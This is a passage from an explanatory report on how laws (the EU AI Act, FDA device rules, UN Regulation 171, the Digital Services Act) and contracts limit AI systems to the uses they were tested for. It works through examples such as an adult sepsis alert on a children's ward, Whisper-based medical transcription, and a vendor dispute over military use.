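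TikTok also said that automated systems already made about 85% of its removals. Like YouTube's 95% in 2020, this figure measures how much of the work software did, but a platform could reach the same percentage by removing many harmless videos.

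## Laws and contracts that tie a system to its tested use

Meta promised to rely on language models only where they had beaten its existing methods in tests, but it set that condition itself and can change it. A law or contract can let someone else enforce such a limit. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule of this kind, though the relevant parts do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

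### What the EU AI Act demands

The AI Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and education. The *provider* is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organization that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. The instructions must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people. Buyers would learn much more from these instructions than from the FDA device summaries described earlier.

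The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to take measures to use the system as instructed. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, the deployer must stop using it and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Operator Obligations 2026 Compliance Guide*.

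These duties would bind deployers to the tested conditions only if the provider writes those conditions into the instructions. If a provider tests a system on one group but describes its purpose broadly, customers remain free to use it on other groups.

None of these duties applies yet, so there can be no recorded case of them stopping a wider use. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed areas and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according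 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could apparently extend a diagnostic alert launched in 2027 to new patients in 2029 without bringing it under the Act, because the design would be the same.

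The amendment also requires the European Commission to decide by August 2027 which duties it can limit for products such as medical devices, where other EU law protects people equally well. The Commission may limit the rules on instructions and on changes of purpose, among others.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

An organization that changes a system can become its legal provider, with the duty to document it and have it assessed. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the organization changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by building a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants. If the system is already high-risk, the organization becomes its provider by making a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that alters the intended purpose or affects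 compliance with the EU AI Act.

The original provider must then help the new one, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This gives makers of general-purpose AI a reason to publish such a warning, and an organization that ignores it may have to find the system's weaknesses itself.

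In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) shows how hard it can be to recognize a substantial modification. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one example, a retailer buys software assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer adds video analysis and starts using the software to judge current employees for promotion, it has probably made a substantial modification.

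The rules are less clear about smaller changes. The retailer might use the unchanged software for applicants to all its jobs, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor's settings page allows the second change, which can alter the risks without changing the code or training data. Hospitals make a similar choice when they set the threshold for Epic's sepsis alert.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the original assessment. A broad scope spares customers a new assessment later, but it should also require the provider to test more widely at the start.

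In another of Schnurr's examples, three programs work together in a hospital. One estimates a patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate when advising on anesthesia, and a third uses it to set alert thresholds on the ward. The first program's maker then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two programs may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers tested them. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

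### Intended use and off-label use in the United States

US device law mainly restricts the maker. If a company promotes a device for a use that the FDA has not authorized, the agency can send a warning letter, have the product seized or ask a court to stop sales. Doctors have more freedom because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. This *off-label* use is often good medicine, especially for children, because makers run fewer trials on them.

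The FDA has enforced the limit on promotion. In May 2023, it sent iRhythm a warning letter about the Zio AT, a wearable monitor that detects abnormal heart rhythms. The agency had cleared the device for patients who were not critically ill and did not need real-time monitoring, but the company was promoting it for high-risk patients. The letter restricted iRhythm's claims but did not limit how doctors could use the device.

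Software often changes after authorization. A law passed in December 2022 lets makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, in which they list future changes, explain how they will test them and assess the risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The maker of an eye-screening program could use a plan to add a second camera. The FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan is not a way to start screening for a new disease.

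Some decision-support software is not legally a device and needs no authorization. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
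- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency will now generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics said the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the FDA's commissioner as saying the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and describes it as unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment.

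Software that issues urgent alerts is not exempt from review. The guidance classifies software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision that can't wait. This description appears to fit alerts like Epic's, though the guidance names no product and is not binding. Similarly, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but software that predicts an event within 24 hours is not.

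The fourth condition gives developers a reason to disclose what they tested. The FDA recommends that they name the intended patients and describe the data and results, so that professionals can identify groups for whom performance is untested. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because its developer does not disclose enough about the test data. But the FDA does not check these disclosures before exempt software is sold. Doctors can also still use a program on children after reading that it was never tested on them.

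### An adult alert on a children's ward

Suppose a company has tested a sepsis alert only on adults, and the alert's instructions say it is for adults. A hospital then uses it in its children's ward. A pulse of 110 is fast for an adult but normal for a two-year-old, so the alert might go off for many children who don't have sepsis. The table assumes that regulators treat the alert as a medical device, and that the AI Act's duties are in force and apply to it.

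| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May the hospital do it? | A doctor may use the alert off-label for a patient, but it is less clear that this freedom covers switching it on for a whole ward | Not while it remains a deployer, because it must follow the instructions |
| Whom must it tell? | Generally no regulator in advance; after a death linked to the device, the FDA and the maker; after a serious injury, the maker | After a serious incident, the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
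| Who answers for harm? | The hospital and its clinicians if they were negligent, and possibly the maker | The hospital, the maker or both, mostly under national law |

In the United States, if the maker's sales staff suggested using the system in the children's ward, the company has promoted a new use and probably needs a new authorization. Just knowing what the hospital is doing does not create a new intended use. An injured child's family could still sue the maker and argue, as the plaintiffs did against Tesla, that the misuse was foreseeable.

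In Europe, lawyers could argue about whether a hospital "modifies" software by switching it on unchanged. The patient population is part of a medical product's intended purpose, so there is a good case that the hospital has changed the purpose and become the provider. It would then need to have the alert assessed for children. EU medical device law already works similarly, imposing the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose.

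The AI Act also has gaps in this example. Its explicit duty to suspend a dangerous system refers to use that follows the instructions, and this hospital has not followed them. The duty to tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them covers the areas listed in the Act, not medical devices as such, so the parents might never hear about the alert. A fine would not compensate them either.

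A safer course under either system would be to run a silent trial on the children's ward first.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

The EU regulates cars through separate vehicle law, so the AI Act's rules on instructions and deployers do not apply to them directly. The main rule for Level 2 systems is UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024. It applies in places that use UN vehicle approvals, including the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. A maker there needs *type approval* from a government authority before selling a model, while US carmakers certify their own vehicles.

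To get approval under Regulation 171, the maker must declare the system's boundaries, the measurable limits within which it is designed to assist the driver. The maker must also explain how the system detects these boundaries and what happens when the car reaches them. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged. The authority examines the maker's documents and has the system tested on a track and on public roads. After the system goes on sale, the maker must report safety-critical events, and the authority can withdraw approval if the system no longer complies.

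Tesla would therefore have to explain how FSD responds to poor visibility before selling it in Europe. In the United States, NHTSA was still asking about this in July 2026, years after FSD went on sale. But manufacturers choose the boundaries they declare, and the regulation does not require a geofence for every system.

Type approval has delayed the wider use of at least one system. Tesla was already selling FSD in North America, but at the end of 2025 it was still seeking approval to offer the supervised version to European customers. Tesla could not sell it in Europe until an authority had examined it, so the delay does not show that FSD would have been unsafe on European roads.

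### Automated moderation under the Digital Services Act

The main EU rules on content moderation, which the AI Act does not list as a high-risk area, come from the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which leaves out Arabic and Hebrew, the languages at issue in Meta's 2023 emergency.

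Platforms must also give users reasons for a removal and a free way to complain. They may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Users can then turn to an independent dispute body. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The reports have revealed weak spots, such as the high success rate of Facebook users' appeals over nudity. They are less useful for comparing platforms, because each company can decide what counts as an error.

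The DSA also sets no maximum error rate. The largest platforms must assess risks, including risks to free expression, before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This requirement might cover Meta's switch to language models. Regulators have made Meta improve its appeals form, as described earlier, but there appears to be no public case in which the DSA stopped a platform from extending automated moderation.

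### What contracts can add

A contract can set narrower limits than the law, and it can do so before a new law takes effect.

| Term | What it does | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | Limits the customer to named purposes, users or patients; the vendor can end the contract or sue if the customer goes further | The vendor may not find out |
| Warranty | Commits the vendor to a stated level of performance; the customer can claim a repair, refund or damages | It may cover only the documented use, or the vendor may sell the product "as is" |
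| Audit right | Lets one party inspect the other's records or tests | Inspections cost money and can strain the relationship |
| Suspension right | Lets the vendor cut off access after a breach | It is hard to use if the software runs on the customer's computers |
| Indemnity | Makes one party pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other | It may exclude use outside the instructions |

In the children's ward example, the hospital could lose its warranty and indemnity as soon as it switched the alert on for children. That gives its lawyers a reason to object, if they are consulted. A vendor that is paid per patient or user has less reason to enforce a restriction, because wider use brings in more money.

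At least one vendor has suspended services because of how a customer used them. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It acted on the newspaper's findings, which suggests that its own checks had not uncovered the use. The prohibition limits what customers may use the software for, but does not restrict them to the conditions in which it was tested. There appears to be no public case of a vendor cutting off a hospital for using AI on kinds of patients it had not been tested on.

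### Whisper in hospitals

In its documentation, OpenAI recommends against using its speech-recognition model Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors can have serious consequences. But OpenAI released Whisper under the MIT License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose and disclaims all warranties. A company that ignores the recommendation does not break the license, and OpenAI can't switch off copies that run on other companies' computers.

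In October 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which transcribes and summarizes conversations between doctors and patients. Whisper sometimes invents text that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts tested.

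Nabla said it had adapted the model to medical language and knew about the problem of invented text. Its error rate may therefore be lower than the one Koenecke and colleagues found. But Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who later doubted a transcript could not check it against the audio.

OpenAI's warning evidently did not stop hospitals from adopting Nabla's tool, which could save doctors time on paperwork. A hospital's contract with Nabla could do more. For example, it could require Nabla to report error rates from the hospital's own consultations and let the hospital keep a sample of recordings for checking, with patients' consent.

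### A dispute over military use

In 2026, the US defense department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law. Anthropic had kept its restrictions, but they could bind the department only when it used Claude, and the department could turn to other suppliers.
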